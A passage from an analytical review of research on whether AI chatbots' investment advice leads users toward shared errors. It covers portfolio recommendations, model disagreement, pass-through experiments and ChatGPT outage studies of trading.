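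Semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the portfolios on average. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks and put 18 to 20% of the money in Nvidia, while Gemini's median portfolio held 4.5 stocks. The average beta was 1.6, so a typical portfolio tended to move by 1.6% when the market moved by 1%. When asked for a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, the models stayed near the top of that range.

The portfolios beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7 percentage points over six months, mostly because the models had chosen a type of stock that was doing well. When Carlin and colleagues compared the recommended stocks with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

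Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention was the main influence on the models' choices. The average recommended company had received 156,800 news articles, against 16,500 for the average company in their wider sample. Attention is hard to separate from success, because large companies and recent winners get more coverage. But if attention does drive the recommendations, the models overlook the same companies as well as favouring the same ones. ThinkAdvisor quotes the researchers as finding that many sectors did not appear in the portfolios. A mid-sized retailer with little press coverage might be missing from every investor's list, whichever chatbot they used.

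The study describes a similar tilt in each model but does not estimate how correlated their errors are. The request may also explain part of the tilt, because a portfolio that must beat an index has to differ from it, and taking more risk is an obvious way to try.

Other requests produce quite different advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Financial Advice* that following GPT-5.2's recommendations would move people towards diversified share funds, larger savings buffers and less investment in shares as they age. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of a wealth platform whose assistant runs on ChatGPT and Gemini. Adopting the assistant raised their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Two people who buy an index fund end up with very similar portfolios without making the same mistake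 about any one company.

The wording of a request seems to matter less than its content. In early trials, Carlin and colleagues found that changes in language or tone made no difference to the answers. But Choukhmane and colleagues found that men and women received different recommendations about how much to invest in shares, and that two thirds of the difference arose because they had written different prompts. People who describe their own circumstances may therefore get more varied advice than people who ask for this year's best stocks.

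Some biases are specific to particular models. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi and colleagues, 2025, cited by Zhang) found systematic preferences for specific products. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee and colleagues, 2025, also cited by Zhang) found that models show built-in preferences when what they learned in training conflicts with market data. A study of Brazilian shares by Cataneo (2026) found behavioural biases that differed between providers, most clearly in how often the models traded. A bias of this kind makes one chatbot's users more like each other and less like another chatbot's users.

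### Six models read the same headline

*When Machines Disagree* (Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of disagreement. The researchers gave 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024, about 3,895 American companies, to models from six providers: OpenAI, Microsoft (which runs OpenAI's models), Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Each model rated every headline as good, bad or unknown for the share price over the next day, week and month, and gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero, so little of the disagreement should be due to chance.

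One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. Four models rated this as good for the next day's price, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it as bad. In the ratings for the next month, those two switched to good, Mistral's switched to bad and the other three answered "unknown". Microsoft's and OpenAI's answers differed for both periods, even though both came from OpenAI's models.

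Most headlines caused less disagreement than this one. Cheng and colleagues coded bad as 1, unknown as 2 and good as 3, and took the standard deviation across the six models. If five models choose good and one chooses unknown, it is 0.41. The models mostly agreed about the next day's price, with an average of 0.30, but differed far more about the next week, with an average of 0.71. The average for the next month was 0.34. The researchers describe these figures as 12 to 39% of the average rating, but that percentage depends on the arbitrary choice of codes.

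To find out why the models differed, Cheng and colleagues took the 1,000 most disputed headlines from each year and extracted the cause and effect in each model's explanation. The causes had an average similarity of 0.39 when two models gave the same rating and 0.30 when they gave different ones, where 1 means identical wording. The researchers conclude that the disagreement comes from different reasoning. The similarity scores support this less than they seem to, because a model that rates news as bad will naturally name a worrying cause. Stronger evidence is that models from different providers treated the same kind of cause differently. When the cause was technological, Google's and Mistral's models were more likely to rate the news as good, while Anthropic's tended to rate it as bad.

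These results are compatible with a high error correlation because the spread between models, like the spread between analysts' forecasts, captures only the part of their errors that they do not share. The average spread for the next day was 8.4 points on the 100-point scale. If the models also had a common error that was typically 20 points, their error correlation would be about 0.85, compared with about 0.26 if the common error was typically 5 points. Cheng and colleagues' measure of disagreement would be the same in both cases.

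The disagreement may still affect trading. When the spread between providers was one standard deviation larger, abnormal trading volume the next day was 4.6% higher, while the order imbalance of retail investors hardly changed. Trading between users of different chatbots would produce this pattern. But ambiguous news also divides people who have never used a chatbot, so the link alone doesn't show that the models caused the trades. The researchers list GPT-4 and Claude 3 among the models behind the chatbots they studied, and current models may agree more or less than these did.

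AI models also behaved differently from one another in Alpha Arena, a live contest in which each received $10,000 to trade US technology stocks for two weeks. According to FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich*, Bloomberg reported that the models "make wildly different decisions when given identical instructions". Even so, more than four fifths of the portfolios lost money. Bloomberg noted that the models traded too much, which could cause losses even when their trades differed.

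### Why models might err alike

Most large models learn from overlapping collections of public text, so a false belief that is common online can enter many of them. This is a plausible cause of shared errors, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kim and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary their training data. A direct test would train otherwise identical language models on separate collections of text. Bommasani and colleagues' results on shared training records support this explanation, but only for small classifiers. The role of media attention in Carlin and colleagues' portfolios is also consistent with it, since heavily covered companies appear more often in training text. But these companies also appear more often in search results, so search could also explain the pattern.

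Preference tuning could also make models more alike, if developers reward similar answers. In this step, which comes after a model has learned from text, developers show it pairs of answers with one marked as better, and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same open model before and after this step. The researchers gave copies of each version questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer, and measured whether the copies got the same questions wrong.

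| Model | Error correlation before preference tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The comparison isolates the tuning step well, but it measures how alike copies of one model are, and those copies differ only because of randomness in how the model picks its words. Tuning that makes a model more decisive will make its copies more alike even if it makes the model less like its competitors. Showing that preference tuning makes different companies' models more alike would require measuring the correlation between those models before and after tuning.

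In a test of four finished models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. By the formula for effective judges, any number of investors who each followed a copy of one model would count as at most about 1.5 independent judges. If each followed a different model, the limit would be 2.5. Variety helps, but much less than the number of competing products might suggest. The models were small, and the questions deliberately targeted common false beliefs, which may have raised both correlations.

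Shared search results could make assistants agree even if the underlying models were quite different. Kim, Begin, Cheng and their colleagues gave every model the same text in their tests, so their results cannot show how much searching adds to agreement. The closest experiment is the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, in which models from two companies made mistakes after reading the same false commentary.

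Rival chatbots appear to rely mostly on different websites. Temso's *Investment Management AI Visibility Report (Q3 2026)* (2026) covers more than 110,000 citations by five AI models in 12 countries. The models' lists of most-cited websites overlapped by about 20% on average, measured as the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of ten, that means about three sites in common. The report is marketing research for investment brands that want chatbots to cite them, and it compares websites, not the claims on them. Two assistants could cite different news sites that repeat the same press release, and users of both would miss whatever it left out.

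## Whether a shared lean survives the investor's own information and judgment

Two investors who get the same answer from the same assistant may still disagree about the retailer. One spent ten years managing shops and doubts the new format will work, while the other has read the accounts and likes the low debt. How similar their decisions are depends on pass-through, the share of the assistant's lean that reaches each user's decision.

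### From pass-through to correlation

An investor's final view can be written as a weighted average:

final view = w × (assistant's view) + (1 − w) × (own view),

where w is the pass-through. Suppose that two investors get the same view from one assistant, that their own views are independent of each other and of the assistant's, and that all of these views have errors with variance σ². The only error the two investors share is the assistant's. It enters each final view with weight w, so the covariance of their final errors is w²σ². Each final view has an error variance of [w² + (1−w)²]σ². Dividing the first by the second gives the error correlation:

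ρ = w² / [w² + (1−w)²].

The table shows what this implies if each separate view is typically off by 20%.

| Pass-through w | Correlation between two users | Typical error of one user | Typical error of the average of very many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 16% | 16% |

Users remain fairly independent at a pass-through (w) of 0.3, but at 0.8 they act almost like a single investor. Averaging the judgments of a large crowd leaves only the assistant's error, multiplied by w.

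A user who cares only about her own accuracy should choose a weight of 0.5 here, because averaging her opinion equally with the assistant's independent and equally reliable one cuts her error the most. But 0.5 is much worse for the crowd than 0.3.

### Pass-through in a pension experiment

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured pass-through directly. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products. A small bonus depended on how their portfolio did in a simulation. They then saw a portfolio from an unnamed AI system and could revise their own. A randomly chosen half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the others saw a cautious one from GPT-4o.

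Participants were randomly assigned to see one of the two portfolios, so any systematic difference between the groups' final choices must come from the advice. The aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the cautious one, and the final portfolios differed by about 14 points. Across all eleven products, 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios (95% confidence interval 30 to 43%). By the formula above, a pass-through of 0.37 implies a correlation of about 0.26 between two users. That is low for a pair, but it caps the effective number of judges at about four.

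A fifth of the participants changed nothing. Nearly all the others moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half the distance.

Some of the resistance came from misplaced confidence. When Choi and colleagues asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may also have formed the belief to justify a decision they had already made. Such overconfidence can hurt an individual investor but still help investors as a group, because it keeps her errors separate from other people's.

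Professional scepticism should work better, since a professional can reject bad advice and accept good advice, but people seem to be poor at this. Choi and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and others (2026) in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's and gave the algorithm only slightly more weight when it was more informative. If investors behave the same way, they will discount a good assistant too much and a faulty one too little.

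The experiment differed from ordinary use in two ways that push its estimate in opposite directions. Participants had to commit to a portfolio before they saw the advice, which probably strengthened their attachment to their own choice. The researchers also showed everyone in a group the same recommendation, whereas real users would have received more varied advice. When asked the same question 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times.

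### Did forecasters absorb the models' errors?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked outside the laboratory for signs that AI models' shared lean carries over into people's judgments. It used Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

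That figure overstates how much the models have in common. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0 and is the same for every model. Suppose two people who know nothing independently pick random probabilities, typically 20 points away from 50%, on questions that are equally likely to go either way. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86, because both errors are negative when the event happens and positive when it doesn't. Better evidence for a shared lean is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some of what they got wrong was also knowable, since the Metaculus crowd's average squared error was about half the best model's.

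To see whether the lean had spread to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models', but the models were often right, and a crowd that is learning the truth will move towards a correct model without consulting it. Spiro therefore used a regression that controlled for movement towards the eventual outcome. With that control, the crowd moved only 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between the models' forecast and the crowd's earlier one. The confidence interval runs from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

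This is weak evidence that investors are safe. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the site reports a median, which barely moves if a minority copy a chatbot. The timing is a bigger problem, because the "after" forecasts are the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024, so nobody could have been copying them. The test could detect pass-through only if the first version of ChatGPT already had the same lean and forecasters took it up almost at once.

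Spiro also compared the crowd's average bias with the models' bias on five topics, such as technology and health. The correlation was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Five topics are far too few to establish either number, and the change was not statistically significant. Still, models trained on human writing could plausibly have learned human biases.

If they have, the formula above is too optimistic, because it treats the user's own view as independent of the assistant's. Suppose investors' own errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another and with the assistant's. With a pass-through of 0.3, the correlation between two users is 0.51 rather than 0.16. Most of that correlation existed before anyone used an assistant, but the assistant also confirms a bias that an independent source might have corrected.

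### Sustainable companies and the analysts who rate them

A test closer to investing concerns ESG, a company's environmental, social and governance record. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral questions from two earlier investor surveys. American retail investors had expected ESG portfolios to return 5.2% a year over ten years and the whole market to return 7.1%. The models' forecasts were 6.6% and 6.8% respectively, which implies that ESG investors would earn only slightly lower returns. Fund managers had expected companies with good environmental and social records to outperform slightly, with an average answer of 0.57 on a scale from −2 to 2. The models' average was 1.19.

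Li and Yu stress that the models also agreed with one another far more than people did. Part of this agreement comes from the method, since they asked each model the same question 100 times with randomness turned down. The lean has weakened in newer models. GPT-5 averaged 2.29 out of 4 when asked how much various environmental and social issues matter for a company's value, exactly the fund managers' average, while GPT-4 Turbo averaged 3.62.

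Li and Yu then asked whether the lean had reached brokerage analysts. They could not observe who used AI, so they ran 32,516 research reports from 2023 and 2024 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 105 reports, or 0.3%, by 59 of the 811 analysts. Li and Yu treated each of these 59 as an AI user from the date of that analyst's first flagged report.

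After that date, the companies these analysts rated as a buy had better ESG records, with an average score of 4.52 from the ratings firm MSCI, up from 4.17. Scores also rose slightly for the companies they rated as a sell, though that change was not statistically significant. A regression comparing the analysts with others covering the same companies showed a similar tilt. By its estimates, AI use made analysts more optimistic than their peers only about companies scoring above roughly 5.2, and slightly less optimistic about the average company, which scores 4.5. Even for a company near the top of the range, the gain in optimism was about a tenth of one step on the five-step scale from strong sell to strong buy.

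These findings all depend on Pangram, the detector Li and Yu chose because it can keep its rate of false alarms at or below 0.5%. At that limit, 32,516 reports would produce about 160 false alarms, more than the 105 reports Pangram flagged. The actual rate may be much lower, but the published limit alone cannot rule out that analysts wrote most of the flagged reports themselves. Pangram also misses analysts who ask a chatbot for an opinion and then write the report unaided, which is the kind of use that matters most for pass-through.

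Random errors of this sort would usually hide a real effect, but systematic errors could create a false one. About 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG, against 36% of the rest. Li and Yu take this as a sign that AI draws analysts' attention to the subject. It could equally mean that the detector misclassifies the stock phrases of sustainability writing as AI-generated, in which case it would flag analysts just as they were becoming interested in ESG for their own reasons. The result suggests pass-through among professionals but does not establish it.

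### When the same assistant gives different answers

Users of one assistant can also diverge because it gives them different answers. If the errors in the answers two users receive have correlation q instead of being identical, the formula becomes ρ = q × w² / [w² + (1−w)²]. Halving q halves the correlation between users even if they trust the assistant as much as before.

Personal details can change an AI assistant's answers considerably. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025) asked 1,272 Americans and GPT-4 to rate shares, bonds and cash from 1 to 5. Without further instructions, GPT-4 gave shares an average rating of 4.6, while people gave them 3.8. In 83% of runs, GPT-4's answers most resembled those of young, high-income people, who make up less than 30% of the population.

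The researchers then told GPT-4 to answer as a man or woman above or below a certain age and income, which gave eight groups. Across the three assets, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of the matching groups of people. Most differences between the simulated groups were in the same direction as those between the human groups. For example, the older groups rated cash higher than the younger groups did in both sets of ratings.

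Fedyk and colleagues asked the model to play an investor, but an assistant has to advise one. Ross and Lo (2026) tested advice in *One Size Fits None* by giving four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. The profiles included details such as age, income, debt and dependants, but the models relied mainly on how much risk the client said they could tolerate. In a statistical reconstruction of the models' choices, that one answer carried 88% of the weight in deciding how much to put into shares for GPT-4o, and 55% for the newer GPT-5.4. Clients in different circumstances may therefore get much the same portfolio if they report the same risk tolerance.

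Searching the web made clients' portfolios more alike. With GPT-5.4, two typical clients had about 53% of their money in the same products without search and about 60% with it. The overlap also rose with the two smaller GPT-5.4 models, but hardly changed with GPT-4o. This is some of the first direct evidence on how search affects agreement. The instructions probably contributed to the increase, because they told every model to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. The model almost never searched when it was left to decide for itself.

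An assistant uses personal details to match risk to the investor's preferences, but those details contain no information about the retailer. A cautious pensioner and an adventurous student may receive different portfolios that are both based on the same double-counting of the retailer's debt.

Private documents could correct a shared lean. A fund that uploads notes from its own calls with a retailer's suppliers gives its assistant a fact that no rival's assistant has, and the answer may change even if the fund trusts the assistant completely. This helps only if other funds don't have the same documents. If an expert network sells the same transcripts to twenty funds, those transcripts would make the funds agree. Most retail investors have no private documents to upload.

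### What could raise reliance

Time pressure may raise pass-through without the investor noticing. Suppose she intends to give the assistant's opinion a weight of 0.4, which would put her correlation with other users at 0.31. But she has thirty earnings reports to read this week, so she reads the assistant's summaries instead of the accounts, and half of what she considers her own view now comes from those summaries. If they have the same slant as the opinion, the slant enters her judgment twice. The true pass-through is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the correlation is 0.84. A second person who has read the accounts would help, which is one reason for human review in venture investing.

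Persuasive wording is another possible cause. In *Biased echoes* (*PLOS ONE*), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann found that chatbots backed their portfolio advice with plausible explanations in a fairly assertive tone, though about 95% of the answers also carried a disclaimer. The study did not test whether people followed the advice. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of explanations by adding a one-paragraph rationale to the recommendation for half of their participants. Pass-through was 41% with the rationale and 32% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to exclude an increase of up to 20 percentage points. A single paragraph is also a weaker treatment than a chatbot that answers every objection.

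Default prompts matter because most people ask in similar ways. Around mid-2023, Winder and colleagues first asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and the Google chatbot now called Gemini for advice on investing $10,000, varying only the investor's age and appetite for risk. American shares made up more than 93% of the money allocated to shares, compared with 59% in a fund that tracks the world market. Over half of the portfolio was in individual shares or actively managed funds. The portfolios held up to 28% in the three shares that investors had recently traded most, compared with 9% in the world fund.

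The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (August and October 2024 versions) and found similar leans and even stronger concentration in a few sectors. Developers have since replaced all of these models. Part of the result comes from the prompt, because a question in dollars suggests an American investor and a request for ticker symbols makes a list of shares more likely.

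If the 37% pass-through from the pension experiment applied here, a user who started with the world fund's mix would move about 13 percentage points further into American shares. That shift is modest for one person, but millions of users would shift in the same direction. The effect on prices would depend on how much money they moved, and ChatGPT outages provide some evidence about that.

Better prompts removed some of the lean. Asking ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification and active management, reduced the American share to about 80% and brought holdings of heavily traded shares down to the world fund's level. Telling it only that the investor wanted to pay no management fees had much less effect. When the researchers asked for investments that would benefit global society, the American share fell again, but the portfolios held far more utilities because ChatGPT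 favoured green energy. Investors who all made that request would have shared a lean towards utilities instead.

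## What trading during ChatGPT outages shows

If an assistant's leanings influence investors' decisions, their trading should change when the assistant stops working. ChatGPT has had many outages during trading hours since early 2023, and several research teams have compared trading during those outages with trading on ordinary days. They agree that people trade less without ChatGPT, but disagree about whether the missing trades would have been well informed or part of a shared overreaction.

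### What an outage can and cannot reveal

An unexpected outage takes ChatGPT away from everyone at a time no investor chose. If the cause is unrelated to the stock market, a change in trading that begins and ends with the outage probably comes from losing ChatGPT. Economists call such an outage a natural experiment. Comparing ChatGPT users with other investors would be misleading, because users differ in other ways, such as trading more often.

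However, trading data do not show who was using ChatGPT. Suppose retail trading falls by 5.6% during an outage. ChatGPT users have cut their own trading by 28% if they normally account for a fifth of retail trading, or by 11% if they account for half. The data also do not show whether these users wanted a definition, a summary of an earnings call or advice on what to buy. Some may have switched to Claude or Gemini within a minute, which would make the effect of losing ChatGPT smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether.

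An outage also leaves earlier beliefs in place. An investor who decided last night, after consulting ChatGPT, that the retailer was too expensive can still sell its shares this morning. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, found something similar on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records who releases trading programs and who trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level, but programs already running kept trading as before. Outage studies therefore measure the effect of new answers and miss any agreement that earlier answers produced.

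### Twenty-one outages and 2,340 stocks

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) is the most direct search for herding. It covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. They lasted between 16 minutes and a whole trading day, and averaged 101 minutes. Xiaoxue He used OpenAI's incident reports to identify the causes of 11 of them. The causes included software bugs and a power failure at a data centre, and none had a plausible link to the stock market.

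The study compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the five preceding trading days, for the same stock. It excludes stocks and intervals with little retail trading, which leaves 2,340 stocks and about 1.56 million intervals. It identifies retail trades using the fact that brokers often fill small investors' orders away from the exchange, at a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price.

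| Measure | Change during outages | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% | 5% level |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% | 5% level |
| Divergence of opinion, inferred from turnover | +0.107 | 1% level |
| Size of net retail order imbalance | from 29.4%, up 0.5 points | not significant |
| Variance of market returns explained by the first principal component | from 17.0% to 11.4% | 1% level |
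| The same for retail order imbalance | from 3.2% to 3.0% | not significant |
| Price impact of a trade | −15% | 5% level |
| Market-level volatility | −27.5% | 1% level |

The first principal component is the single common movement that explains the most variation across stocks. When it explains less, stocks are moving more independently. He concludes that ChatGPT makes retail investors' beliefs more alike, both about individual stocks and across the market. As a result, he argues, private mistakes that would otherwise cancel out become a risk that no one can diversify away.

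The evidence that retail trading fell during outages is fairly convincing. The fall hardly changes when He leaves out days with company news, outages near major economic announcements, or very short outages. If He treats each outage as having happened a day earlier, the fall is less than half as large and not statistically significant. The evidence that investors' judgments became less alike is much weaker.

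### Did investors disagree more, or did they only trade less?

Investors' order imbalance rose slightly during ChatGPT outages, though it should have shrunk if ChatGPT pushes investors to the same side of the market. Across the whole market, retail order imbalances in different stocks did not become noticeably less alike. Within industries, however, the share of their variation explained by the first principal component fell from 2.5% to 1.5%. These measures are the closest to correlated judgment because they record what retail investors bought and sold, whereas stock prices also respond to institutions and economic news.

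Net retail buying fluctuated about 1.3% more from one interval to the next during outages. He takes this to mean that ChatGPT normally steadies retail trading by removing disagreement. But fewer trades also make the balance between buying and selling more erratic, just as the percentage of heads tends to be further from 50% in 50 coin tosses than in 100. If trades were independent, 6.3% fewer of them would raise the fluctuation by about 3%, so the drop in trading could explain the observed increase without any change in investors' opinions.

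The measure of divergent opinions has a similar weakness. It starts with the share of a company's stock that retail investors trade in five minutes and subtracts turnover in the whole market. Its average is −1.16, which suggests that market turnover includes trading by institutions and is much larger than the retail share. If all trading falls by 10% during an outage, the gap between the two numbers narrows and the measure rises by about 0.12, even if retail investors disagree as much as before. A 6% fall raises it by about 0.07. He found a rise of 0.107, which lies between these two figures, and estimates of the fall in total volume during outages range from 6% to 10%.

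Another of He's measures avoids this subtraction by comparing retail turnover with the level predicted from the size of price moves. It also rose during outages. But price volatility fell by 9% and retail volume by less than 6%, so turnover could look unusually high for the size of the price moves even if disagreement had not increased.

The principal components have a different problem, because He calculates them from one day of returns for each outage but from up to five days combined for the comparison. Suppose the market's common movement has a variance of 1 on each of four quiet days and 6 on one turbulent day, while each stock's own movement always has a variance of 4. The common movement then accounts for 20% of the variance on a quiet day and 60% on the turbulent one, an average of 28%. Combining the five days first gives 33%. The two methods therefore differ by about five points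 on the same five days, compared with He's gap of 5.6 points.

He adjusts for short samples by subtracting the share of the variance that the first component would explain if the stocks were unrelated, but this works poorly when there are very few intervals. With only two intervals, the first component explains 100% of the variance whether or not the stocks are related, so the adjusted figure is always zero. A 16-minute outage contains only a few intervals, and its comparison sample contains up to five times as many.

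### Unusual days in the comparison

Some of the ordinary days used for comparison were unusually turbulent. For the outage of 20 March 2023, the comparison days are 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The outage of 26 December 2024 ran from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. on the day after Christmas, when trading is usually quiet. One of its comparison windows is the same two hours on 18 December, when prices plunged after a Federal Reserve announcement and the S&P 500 closed almost 3% lower. In both cases, volatility would have been lower during the outage window even if ChatGPT had been working, and stocks would probably have moved together less.

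These two outages make up 15% of the outage minutes, so they may not account for the whole result. But all of He's tests that drop particular outages keep both of these, and the supplementary tests do not cover market-level volatility or the principal components. The market's return is the same for every stock, so the evidence for these outcomes consists of 21 outages rather than 1.56 million observations.

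The size of the volatility result is another reason for doubt. A 27.5% fall in volatility means variance fell by almost half. Access to ChatGPT would then have been responsible for nearly half the variance of market returns, even though outages reduced retail trading by only 5.6%. Institutions also use ChatGPT, but economic news and trading by people who were not using it move the market too.

Wu's blockchain data show how easily comparisons with matched days can mislead. In one comparison, forced sales of borrowers' collateral during AI outages ran at a quarter of their level on nearby days, a statistically significant difference. But the drop did not reliably start and end with the outages, and such sales come in bursts when prices move. Wu leaves the drop unexplained rather than attributing it to AI.

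### Better liquidity or less information?

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, studied ChatGPT outages before He did and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They used eight outages between February and August 2023. The list in He's study includes eleven from the same months, so the two studies probably share many days and should not count as independent evidence.

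Researchers found that total trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. The decline was roughly 10% according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, both articles from the researchers' own university. It became marked only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to decide what to do, not to place orders. The decline was larger for companies with fresh news. It was also larger among institutions than among retail investors, contrary to the idea that ChatGPT mainly helps small investors.

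Both studies found that each trade moved prices less during outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao read this as a loss of informed trading. To see why, suppose the retailer's shares are equally likely to be worth $18 or $22, and one trader in five knows which. The rest buy or sell at random. When a dealer receives a buy order, the chance that the shares are worth $22 rises to 60%, so she has to charge $20.40 to avoid losing money on average. Likewise, she can pay a seller only $19.60. If just one trader in ten is informed during an outage, she can charge $20.20 and pay $19.80. The gap between her prices, the bid-ask spread, halves from 80 to 40 cents because fewer of the traders she deals with know more than she does.

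An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), did find narrower spreads during outages, and so did He, who takes them as a sign that ChatGPT normally harms liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. Dealers also widen their spreads when customers all want to sell at once, because they may be left holding a falling stock. Retail investors normally reduce this risk slightly by trading against recent price moves. In He's data, they traded against overnight moves more strongly during outages, but their response to the returns of earlier days did not clearly change.

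Narrower spreads are therefore consistent with both accounts. Lower price impact is too, because He measures it only five minutes after each trade, which is too soon to tell whether a price has moved for a good reason or moved too far.

The accounts differ about what happens to prices next, because price moves based on real news tend to last, while those based on shared error tend to reverse. If ChatGPT helps people find real information, trades should predict returns less well during an outage, and prices should take longer to absorb the day's news. If instead it leads people to overreact together, price moves during an outage should reverse less.

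### What later returns show

He tested this by checking whether retail order imbalance predicts returns. When ChatGPT was working, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling but were higher after three to five days, which is consistent with overreaction. This pattern weakened or reversed during outages, although for selling the estimates of the change were significant only at the 10% level, and the five-day estimate was not significant even at that level.

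The study's estimates include a significant effect of outages on the buying side at three days, although he reports none. It is the only effect of outages on return prediction in that comparison that is significant at the 1% level. The estimates imply the following returns, relative to stocks in which retail buying and selling were balanced.

| Retail investors only | Return over three days, ChatGPT working | Return over three days, ChatGPT down |
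|---|---|---|
| Sold | +0.20% | −0.29% |
| Bought | +0.16% | −0.39% |

Stocks with lopsided retail trading during an outage fell afterwards, whether investors had mostly bought or mostly sold them. Investors therefore did better without ChatGPT when judged by their sales, but worse when judged by their purchases. Neither account predicts this, and it may reflect little more than which stocks happened to fall in the days after 21 outages.

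The test with fake outages adds to the doubt, because the five-day reversal after selling changed more than it did for real outages, and the change was significant at the 10% level. The method He used to identify retail trades is also disputable. *Revisiting Boehmer et al. (2021)* (2024) compared it with another method and found that the two led to different conclusions about retail investors' ability to predict returns between 2016 and 2021.

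Cheng, Lin and Zhao also have less direct evidence about the longer term. In the 2024 version, they used the fall in a company's trading volume during outages to gauge how much its investors relied on AI. Companies with more AI-assisted trading had share prices that better reflected their fundamentals in the long run. These companies may differ in other ways that also make their prices more informative, such as publishing more news worth analysing.

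*Generative AI and Asset Management* supports the idea that some users gain real information. It found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points a year higher than other hedge funds, and it used ChatGPT outages to help establish that AI was the cause. Another version of the paper (2025) puts the advantage at 1.8 to 3.5 points. Other kinds of investment company gained nothing significant from AI. Both accounts could therefore be right, with specialists using ChatGPT to find information and less expert users overreacting.

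### Whether people act on the answers

Comparing trades with a model's reading of the same information gives more direct evidence of whether investors act on its judgment. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin Business School, 2025) describes research in which retail trading began to follow AI-generated sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and stopped following it during outages. We would expect this pattern if the model's judgment influenced users' trades. But short sellers, whom the researchers regard as sophisticated, had traded in line with the same sentiment for years before ChatGPT, so retail investors may have been catching up with a useful signal instead of adopting a new mistake.

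ChatGPT's users may also trade against people who rely on other models. Cheng and colleagues, who compared models from six providers, found that stocks on which the models disagreed earned lower returns over the following week. They attribute this to optimists buying while pessimists find it hard to sell short, so the price starts too high and then falls. The effect was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages. If that explanation is correct, disagreements between chatbots become disagreements between the investors who use them, so those investors don't all make the same mistake.

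Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted longer than any outage. According to He's review, Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) found that the ban increased the correlation across investors' holdings and made their portfolios more volatile, without changing their abnormal returns. Because volatility also rose, the correlation is probably between shares within each investor's portfolio. If so, investors diversified less without ChatGPT, but the result does not show whether they became more like one another.

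CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* compares the years before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It reports lower volatility and better liquidity for companies with plenty of public information, whereas the outage studies imply that ChatGPT raises volatility and widens spreads. Similar research, described in University at Buffalo School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, also found less informed trading and larger retail order imbalances after the launch. Larger imbalances are a sign of correlated trading, which He looked for during outages but did not find. However, interest rates and share prices also changed a great deal over those two years, so a comparison around the launch is weaker evidence than a sudden outage.

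### Why the benefits might peak

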